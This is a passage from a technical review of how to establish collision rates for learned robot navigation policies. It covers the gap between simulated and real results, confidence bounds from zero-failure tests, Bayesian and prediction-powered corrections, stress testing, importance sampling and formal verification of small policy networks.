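Real tests can also distort the comparison. In *CostNav* (2025), a simulation-trained policy drove a delivery robot through eight scenarios on a real pavement, and in two of them a safety operator stopped the robot before a collision had finished. The recorded slowdown understated how hard the impact would have been, so *CostNav* substituted calculated values. In one case it assumed the 50-kilogram robot would have bounced back at its original speed of 1 metre per second, which gives an impulse of $2 \times 50 \times 1 = 100$ newton-seconds. This is a cautious upper estimate, but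 comparing it with a simulated impact means comparing two calculations.

### Why a good ranking does not give a collision rate

The highest published correlations come mostly from robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for a benchmark that covers both navigation and handling objects, but that figure comes from tasks such as picking up objects. The paper does not compare the navigation task with real runs. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks, all for robot arms.

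Even a perfect correlation would leave the real collision rate unknown. If the real and simulated rates of every policy follow the line

$$r_i = a + b\,s_i \quad \text{with } b > 0,$$

the correlation is exactly 1, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Suppose a simulator understates every collision rate tenfold, so that $a = 0$ and $b = 10$:

| Policy | Simulated collision rate | Real collision rate | Real collisions at 200 trips a day |
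|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1 a day |
| B | 0.1% | 1% | 2 a day |
| C | 0.2% | 2% | 4 a day |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, and the developers would be right to choose policy A. But if they told the warehouse operator to expect one collision every ten days, they would be wrong, because there would be one every day. The simulated results support a comparison claim and a simulation-rate claim, but not a real-world-rate claim.

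Simulation can underestimate or overestimate real performance. In *DREAM* (2026), a reconstructed scene ranked three robot-arm policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation than in reality on three of four tasks. Both simulators would still be useful for choosing a policy.

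A high correlation does not guarantee a good choice of policy either. Across the three Idealworks policies among static obstacles, the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.91. This is higher than in Kadian and colleagues' tuned simulator, but it comes mainly from one policy that did badly in both simulation and reality. Even so, the twin policy did slightly better in the replica than the policy that did much better in the real building. A low correlation can also mislead. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

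Many researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how much a wrong ranking could cost. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap to any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, and then averages these gaps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_j\;|r_i - r_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For the Idealworks obstacles, the twin and photorealistic policies each have a violation of 28.5 percentage points and the general policy has none, so the average is 19 points. Ranawaka and colleagues report an average of 1.8 points for their robot arms. The measure reveals a ranking error that is not apparent from the correlation of 0.91. Like the correlation, however, it does not show whether the simulator predicts absolute rates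 correctly, and it would be zero in the tenfold example.

The Idealworks data give little support for measuring the simulator's error once and correcting every later result by the same factor, because the error differed between policies. Among static obstacles, the general policy had 1.7 times as many collisions per trial in the replica as in the real building, and the photorealistic policy had 1.2 times as many. The twin policy had 0.28 collisions per trial in the replica and none in the real building. A correction measured on one policy could therefore be badly wrong for the next, so a claim about a new policy's real collision rate needs real trips driven by that policy.

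## How many trials does a collision-rate claim need?

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 30 real trips without a collision. A robot that collides on 5% of its trips would also complete 30 trips without one about a fifth of the time, so the developers can claim only that the true collision rate is below some limit, which depends on the number of trips.

### No collisions in n trips

If every trip has the same collision probability $p$ and the trips are independent, the chance of no collisions in $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

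$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trips without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate | Time for one robot at 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | less than a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 days |
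| about 3 million | one in a million | 41 years |

"95% confidence" here means that if the true collision rate were above the bound, a test with no collisions would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

Some authors use a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%, compared with 13.9% under the one-sided bound. Either figure applies to the 20 clean trials of the Go2 robot that Qian and colleagues reported.

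The example claim about the simulated collision rate, fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 episodes, needs about 3,000 simulated episodes without a collision. A fast simulator could run even three million episodes, which at 200 steps each would take six times as many steps as Jestel and colleagues used to train one policy. But the resulting bound on the collision rate would apply only to the simulator.

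A robot that only just meets the claimed rate will probably fail the test. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Developers who plan a test that allows no collisions therefore need a robot whose true rate is well below the claimed one.

Evaluators also need to set the number of trips in advance. If they restart the count after every collision, they will eventually get 300 clean trips in a row, whatever the true collision rate. A robot that collides on 2% of its trips would get there after about 21,000 trips on average, which is a small number in simulation.

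### When some trips end in a collision

For a non-zero count, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the same reasoning at both ends. If $k$ of $n$ trips fail, the lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ of the 95% interval satisfy

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

The chance of seeing $k$ or more failures would be 2.5% if the failure rate were $p_L$, and the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer would be 2.5% if it were $p_U$.

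A policy that succeeds in 25 of 30 trials has an observed success rate of 83.3%, the same rate that the best learned policy achieved among static obstacles in the Idealworks building. The exact interval for the success rate runs from 65.3% to 94.4%, so the failure rate could be between 5.6% and 34.7%. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a failure rate of 3.3% to 30.0%, with an upper limit that is too low. After a test without failures, the same formula gives an interval of zero width. *Physical AI* recommends exact intervals, or the similar Wilson intervals, when rates are close to 0 or 1.

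Each collision adds substantially to the number of trips needed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developers need roughly the following:

| Collisions during the test | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Comparing two policies can take fewer trials if both attempt the same episodes. Suppose the old policy collides in 2% of episodes and the new one in 1%. With separate random episodes, the developers need about 2,300 per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both policies drive the same episodes, and the new one collides only in episodes where the old one also does, about 800 are enough. McNemar's test, which *Physical AI* recommends for matched trials, makes this reduction possible by counting only the episodes in which the two policies had different outcomes.

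### Trips that are not independent

All these numbers rest on the assumption that each trip is an independent draw from the operating conditions. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or operator, or belong to one continuous run.

Repeated routes are a common reason that trips aren't independent. Suppose the 300 collision-free trips consist of ten fixed routes, each driven 30 times. If the route alone determines whether the robot collides, the repetitions add no information. The developers then have ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the collision rate is 26% instead of 1%. In a real warehouse, people and pallets move between trips, so the repetitions do add some information, but the developers can't estimate how much from a test without collisions.

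The same reasoning applies to the building and the robot. Three thousand trips in one warehouse can support a claim about that warehouse, but for a claim about warehouses in general, they provide a sample of only one. Trials on a robot with a perfectly level scanner provide little evidence about a robot whose scanner tilts down by 2 degrees.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports an unusually large real-world test of 500 trials with a Jackal robot in one laboratory. The safety rate was 99.2%, close to the 99.1% in a matching simulation, but the success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory. If 99.2% means four unsafe trials, the exact interval for the unsafe share is 0.2% to 2.0%. That interval applies only to trials in the same laboratory, and running another 500 there would not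 extend it to a second building.

Collisions can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. For example, conditions that cause a failure may persist, or a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state. In the warehouse, a pallet sticking out into an aisle could cause a collision on every trip until somebody moves it.

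Their model adds one number to the collision rate $p$: the probability $\lambda$ that a collision follows directly after another. The chance of $n$ clean trips is then

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p(1-\lambda)}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda$ equals $p$, this reduces to the formula for independent trips. For a robot with a true collision rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trips depends heavily on the clustering:

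| Chance that the next trip also ends in a collision | Chance of 300 clean trips |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent trips) | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 73% |

In the last case, the developers would need about 3,000 trips without a collision to rule out a 1% collision rate, ten times as many as if the trips were independent.

Salako and Zhao also show that a test with a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a test with none. An unreliable system whose failures come in rare, long bursts would also tend to produce long runs without failures, and a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts.

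When the software changes, developers have to restart the trial count from zero unless they can justify transferring some of the earlier evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Retraining can change every weight in a policy's network, so the new policy may collide on a route that the old one completed 1,000 times.

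### One trained policy or the training method

Testing a policy on more episodes reduces the uncertainty about that policy, but not the variation between training runs. The 12.2% collision rate of Jestel and colleagues' graph specialist comes from three networks, each trained in a separate run and tested on 4,000 maps. The standard error for each network is only about half a percentage point, but the rates differed much more than that between runs. A standard 95% interval for the average over all possible training runs therefore extends from about 3% to 21%, and testing each network on a million maps would hardly narrow it.

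A clean result over several seeds needs the same care. *CeDR-Nav* averages its simulated results over three training seeds, each tested on 100 tasks per scenario. In one scenario, the smallest robot has a success rate of 100% and a collision rate of 0%. If all 300 episodes were clean, there are three possible bounds:

- Averaged over these three networks, the collision rate is below 1.0%.
- For any one of the networks, which drove only 100 episodes, the rate is below 3.0%.
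- Up to 63% of future training runs could still produce a bad policy, since three good runs out of three are weak evidence about the next one.

(The table of results uses whole percentages, so "0%" could hide one collision in 300. The first bound would then be 1.6%.)

The number of seeds matters to the warehouse operator only if the developers plan to retrain the policy for each new site and rely on results from earlier sites.

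### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long systems such as aircraft controls would need to be tested. Suppose the software must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

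Fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement did not make testing practical for the six programs Butler and Finelli examined, even though their failure rates had fallen steadily as faults were removed. For the first program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

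The one exception they identify is a system that rarely receives an input but can be tested very quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A robot simulator can speed up testing in a similar way, but only for claims about the collision rate in simulation.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

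That is the easiest of the three goals they considered. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, because the relative error depends on the number of deaths. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

More frequent events take much less driving to measure. With no failures, the same fleet could show in two months that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate, and in one month that its rate of reported crashes is no higher. In the warehouse, one robot could show in 15 days of driving without a rack collision that fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 ends in one. For the example real-world-rate claim, that fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 trips involve contact with a person, one robot would have to drive for 41 years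 without such contact.

A fleet of 100 robots could complete those three million trips in 150 days. But the robots would be driving among people for five months before anyone had shown that they met the claim, and nobody could change the policy during that time.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound assumes that nothing is known about the robot before testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that engineers usually have evidence before the first test drive, such as verification of the emergency-braking system. Bayesian inference can include this evidence in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update the prior with the test results.

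A complete prior is hard to justify, and when failures are rare its details strongly affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and the method then finds the prior that satisfies this statement but gives the least favourable conclusion. For a clean test, the worst case is a probability $\theta$ that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ and a probability $1-\theta$ that it is just above the claimed bound $p$. The confidence after $n$ clean trips is then

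$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's example, with a goal of one hundredth as many deaths as human drivers cause. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

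For the warehouse robot's one-in-a-million claim, with a goal of one in 100 million, the formula gives:

| Confidence before testing | Clean trips needed for 95% confidence | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 750,000 | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 41 years |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 71 years |

Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the required testing by three quarters, but ten years is still impractical for one robot. The method is more useful for moderate claims. Zhao and colleagues consider a bound of one failure in 1,000 miles for robots such as those that inspect offshore rigs. If there is already 90% confidence that the robot meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 without prior evidence.

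The main question is whether the 90% prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues allow simulations as a source of prior confidence, but the navigation studies give little reason to be 90% sure that a good simulated result will hold in the real building. Verifying a simple, separate safety system would be a better source. Collision-free trips also cannot support a claim that the collision rate is below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

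Failures sharply weaken the conclusion. After 43 deaths, a count consistent with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles to support that rate. Kalra and Paddock's analysis requires about 5 billion.

Test records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the reliability claim can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. A warehouse log should therefore separate needless stops from cases where the robot missed a person.

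### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SureSim, which uses real trials to measure the simulator's error. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

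The developers first draw a random sample of $n$ situations. They run each one in reality, with outcome $Y_i$, and recreate it in the simulator, with outcome $f_i$. They then simulate a much larger number $N$ of further situations from the same distribution, with outcomes $f'_j$. If 1 stands for a collision and 0 for none, the simpler version of the estimator is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j}_{\text{simulated rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

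The correction, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the paired runs. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired runs in the simulated average, which uses the data more efficiently.

Suppose the warehouse robot collides in 1% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, there are four real collisions and one simulated one. The corrected estimate is

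$$1\% + (4\% - 1\%) = 4\%.$$

This estimate equals the real collision rate in the paired runs because the simulated collision rate was the same for the paired situations as for the larger set. If the robot had collided in 2% of the 10,000 runs, the estimate would be 5%, since the 100 paired situations would have been easier than average.

The precision depends on whether the simulated collision happened in the same situation as one of the real ones:

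| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| SureSim, simulated collision matches a real one | 1.7 points |
| 100 real runs alone | 2.0 points |
| SureSim, simulated collision does not match | 2.2 points |

Without a match, the outcomes differ in five runs instead of three, and the correction becomes noisier than the real results it is meant to improve. Even with a match, SureSim saves only about 24% of the roughly 132 real runs that the same precision would take without simulation.

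### What SureSim saved, and where it failed

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on robot arms, not on navigation. A Franka Panda arm picked up objects from a set of about 120, most of them toy kitchen items, and was scored between 0 and 1 on each attempt. Each analysis used 60 paired evaluations.

The first policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, had a correlation of about 0.7 between its real and simulated scores. Adding 700 simulations reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the hardware trials. The second, more general policy had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim saved more than 20% of the trials. Further simulations soon stopped helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of paired trials.

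A third test used only the general policy's easier starting positions. The policy scored 0.98 on average, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) states that simulation helps only when the variance of the differences is smaller than the variance of the real scores.

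When collisions are rare, the rule reduces to requiring that more than half of the simulated collisions in the paired runs match a real one. The Idealworks twin policy would have failed this test among static obstacles because it collided often in the replica but never in the real building.

Badithela and colleagues improved the match by using the same random seed in both settings and averaging 20 simulated runs with slightly shifted starting positions. The warehouse robot's developers could do the same with starting positions and pallet positions. Pairing is harder with pedestrians because a simulated person has to react to the robot as the real one did.

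### Follow-ups in driving and robot testing

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, developed a similar estimator for self-driving cars and four-legged robots. They multiply all the simulated outcomes by a factor $\beta$, which they estimate from the data. A factor of 1 gives SureSim's simpler estimator, and a factor of 0 ignores the simulator. With the best factor, $n$ paired runs and $k$ further simulations, the variance is

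$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With plenty of simulations, a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. In the worked example without a match, the best factor would be close to zero, and the standard error would be 2.0 points instead of 2.2.

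However, developers have to estimate the factor and the variance from the same few real trials. Badithela and colleagues point out that when the sample is small, the resulting intervals may contain the true value less often than stated. Luo and colleagues stress that estimating averages is only one part of validation, and that rare, severe outcomes need separate attention. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach by training a neural network to predict the real outcome, so it does not need an exact simulated copy of every real trial.

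*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that needs no pairs. It builds on an estimator from *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026). For every candidate value $\mu$ of the real collision rate, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value before each real trial. A set of simulators determines the size of each bet, but whether the gambler wins depends only on real outcomes. Once the wealth reaches 20, the method rejects the candidate with 95% confidence. Poor simulators widen the interval of unrejected candidates, but the guarantee still holds, and developers may stop testing at any time.

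In tests that included a mobile robot with an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from other methods with valid guarantees. With 30 trials or fewer, they were 32% narrower. None of these tests measured collision rates in navigation.

If a robot never collides, no betting strategy improves on the rule of three. Even with the largest bet the method allows, each collision-free trip multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most $1/(1-\mu)$. The wealth can therefore reach 20 only once $(1-\mu)^n$ is at most 0.05, which is the same condition that gives the zero-failure bound.

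SureSim has the same limit for a different reason. A simulator without glass doors will never reproduce a collision with one, so the developers need paired trips to show that such unpredicted collisions are rare. To show with 95% confidence that these collisions happen on fewer than one trip in a million, the developers would need about three million paired trips with no unpredicted collision.

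## Can searching for failures or formal proof replace more trials?

Most developers cannot run three million paired trips. They can use a simulator more efficiently by steering it towards collisions, or they can try to prove that the policy never makes certain mistakes. Searches are good at finding faults, and proofs can rule some faults out completely, but both cover only the situations that their designers included.

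### Steering the simulator towards a collision

To search for failures, developers describe a scenario as a list of numbers, such as obstacle positions, a pedestrian's path and the error in each sensor reading. They also choose a score that falls as the robot gets closer to a collision, such as its smallest clearance during the episode. An optimiser then changes the numbers, reruns the episode and keeps the changes that lower the score.

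Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, searched for failures in ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. They started from five hand-made scenes, such as a 10-metre trip between two boxes 2 metres apart. An optimiser then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot closer to them, which produced 429 tests. The first navigation algorithm succeeded in 40.3% of them, and a separate safety function stopped the robot in 42.2%. Most problems came from gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, so the developers knew what to fix.

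A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests. This comparison is biased towards the newer algorithm, because the search had tailored the tests to the older one's weaknesses. When Khatiri and colleagues generated 422 tests against the newer algorithm, its success rate was 68.3%, still much better than the older algorithm's 40.3%. In one of the five scenes, however, its success rate rose from 69.2% to 89.8% on the tests designed for it. This is possible because the search minimised clearance, and a robot can pass close to an obstacle and still reach its goal.

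A guided search can also take more computing time. Sohail and colleagues used an explainable-AI method to guide their search for pixel changes that made the simulated rover fail. The search's median success rate rose from 53.85% to 70.0%, but its median running time also rose, from about 63 to 99 minutes.

### Looking for the most likely collision

An optimiser that accepts any collision may produce absurd ones, such as a person sprinting at the robot while every sensor fails. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely collision instead. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe it as a Markov decision process in which the learning program controls the robot's surroundings:

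1. The simulator resets to a chosen starting situation.
2. The learning program, called the solver, chooses what the surroundings do next, such as how a pedestrian accelerates and how wrong the sensor readings are.
3. The simulator applies this choice and lets the robot respond. It then reports how likely the choice was and whether a collision has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward and chooses again, until there is a collision or time runs out.

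Over many episodes, the solver learns to maximise its total reward. Leaving out an optional training aid, the reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -\alpha - \beta f & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -g(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is large, so any collision scores better than none. The term $\beta f$ can penalise the distance left between the pedestrian and the vehicle, which helps the solver early on. The penalty $g(a)$ grows as the choice $a$ becomes less likely. If $g(a) = -\log P(a)$, the penalties sum to the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely collision scores best. The method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. The solver can also settle on a collision that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

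Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 11 metres per second. At each step, the solver controlled six numbers for each pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. They compared a tree search solver with a deep reinforcement learning solver by counting simulator steps.

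| Pedestrians at the start | Steps, tree search | Steps, reinforcement learning | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | Pedestrian |

Reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search needed, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. The tree-search counts are averages for single runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for a reliable result. A single tree search found a collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 steps.

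Only the second scenario revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and the developers learned nothing about how to improve it. A search on the warehouse robot could likewise return unhelpful cases in which people walk into a parked robot. To prevent this, the developers could count a contact as a failure only if the robot was moving and had time to stop.

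Researchers have since applied the method to ferries as well as aircraft and cars, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), the solver controls a virtual worker in a factory robot's work area. The paper recommends such searches for finding hazards early, when they are cheap to fix, but not as a replacement for later testing and validation.

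### When the search finds nothing

A search that ends without a collision shows that one optimiser, with a limited number of runs, found none among the scenarios it could create. It may have missed collisions in those scenarios, and it can't find a collision with anything left out of the numbers that describe a scenario, such as a glass door. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. Developers can check a search by adding a known fault to the policy and seeing whether the search finds it.

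The result also gives no collision rate, because the zero-failure bound applies only to randomly drawn episodes. Finding the most likely collision would not give a rate either. No other single collision could be more likely, but a million different collisions with a probability of one in a billion each add up to a rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Getting a rate from biased episodes

Importance sampling does produce a rate. Developers make dangerous episodes more common than they should be, then give each one less weight to compensate.

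Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the formula for how precise plain sampling is. If the true collision probability is $P$ and the developers run $N$ random episodes, the standard error as a share of $P$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{N P}}.$$

For a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, an error of 10% requires about a million runs, which would include about 100 collisions.

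In importance sampling, the developers draw episodes from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, instead of the original distribution $p$. If $c(x_i)$ is 1 when episode $x_i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,c(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot collides only when someone steps out in front of it on a wet floor. This happens in 1 in 1,000 episodes, and the robot collides in a tenth of them, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The developers choose a proposal in which half the episodes contain this situation. Each of these episodes gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs they would expect 500 collisions, which gives

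$$\hat{P} = \frac{500 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Since 5% of the runs now end in a collision, about 1,900 runs are enough for an error of 10%, instead of a million.

The estimate is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every kind of collision that the original distribution can. Suppose the robot also collides equally often with pallets that stick out into an aisle, but the biased episodes never include such a pallet. The true rate is then 2 in 10,000, but the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000. Extra runs make the estimate look more precise but don't correct this error.

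Including such pallets very rarely is hardly better. If they appear in 1 in 100,000 biased episodes instead of 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,900 runs has a 99.8% chance of containing no pallet collision. A single such collision would have a weight of 100 and push the estimate above 5%. The estimates would average to the correct value over many tests, but almost all of them would be too low.

Drawing a tenth of the episodes from the original distribution limits every weight to 10, which prevents such extreme estimates. But only 190 of 1,900 runs would then be ordinary episodes, too few to reveal an unknown type of collision that happens once in 10,000 episodes. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out collisions at that rate would take about 30,000 ordinary episodes.

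### How well importance sampling works in practice

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network to choose the proposal at each step of an episode. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios from all its steps, so small differences build up. If each ratio is 0.9, a 100-step episode has a weight of about 0.00003.

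In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a pedestrian at a crossing. The collision probability, estimated from 10 million plain runs, was 0.000059 (about 1 in 17,000). With 50,000 runs, estimates from the trained proposal were off by 9% on average, and those from plain sampling by 28%. Plain sampling was probably lucky in its ten repeats, since its expected average error is 46% when 50,000 runs contain only about three collisions.

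In the same study, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright and could fail by letting it fall left or right. The cross-entropy method, an established way of choosing a proposal, learned to push in only one direction, so it missed one type of failure and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The estimates varied so little between repeats, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that repeating the test would not have exposed the error.

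Kruse and colleagues found a larger error with a simulated fighter jet that had to pull out of a dive. The true failure probability was 0.43%, but two standard methods gave estimates of practically zero, after 652,500 and 895,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would have had a relative error of about 2%. The researchers' improved methods covered the failures better, but the estimates were still about 61% too low.

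Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a claim about the failure rate in simulation, provided the developers check the method against plain sampling on an event common enough to measure both ways. For instance, they might first estimate how often the robot comes within 20 centimetres of someone. Disagreement between the two estimates would reveal a problem after relatively few trials, although agreement would not guarantee that the proposal distribution covers every type of collision.

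### Checking every possible sensor reading

Neural-network verification checks a whole range of sensor readings at once, whereas random and guided tests try one reading at a time. Developers specify an input region, such as all readings with an obstacle close ahead and free space to the sides, and an output that the policy must never give there, such as "forward". A program called a solver then either finds a reading in the region that produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists.

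*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied formal verification to policies for the TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled research robot. Each policy received only nine numbers: seven lidar distances, measured 30 degrees apart with a range of 1 metre, and the direction and distance to the goal. It used two layers of 16 artificial neurons to select one of three actions, which were moving forward, turning left and turning right.

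Such small networks suit the solver, Marabou. Each of the 32 neurons outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any given pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. There are about 4.3 billion patterns, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

The researchers trained 780 policies with three learning algorithms, and each policy had succeeded in at least 96% of its training episodes. They checked six properties. Three were about whether the robot would collide in its next step with an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three were about whether it would turn on the spot endlessly, either alternating left and right or making full circles in one direction.

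Of the 780 policies, 752 could drive into an obstacle even though they had room to turn away. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The researchers reproduced some of the faults on a physical robot.

A single bad reading anywhere in the input region is enough to fail a check, even though it may hardly ever occur in practice, so these results do not mean that 96% of the policies collided often. They are useful for choosing between policies that look equally good in ordinary tests, but they can't be converted into a collision rate.

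The study also shows that a search can miss many violations. The solver found 2,126 violations of the collision properties across the 780 policies. A gradient-based search, which adjusts the readings step by step towards the forbidden output, found only 1,421 of them, missing a third. When the search found no violation, it could not prove that none existed.

### One safe decision and a safe trip

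A policy proven to pass all the collision checks can still hit something, because the proof covers only the policy's inputs, and these may not show the obstacle. If the sensor beams are 30 degrees apart, for example, a chair leg can easily fit between two of them.

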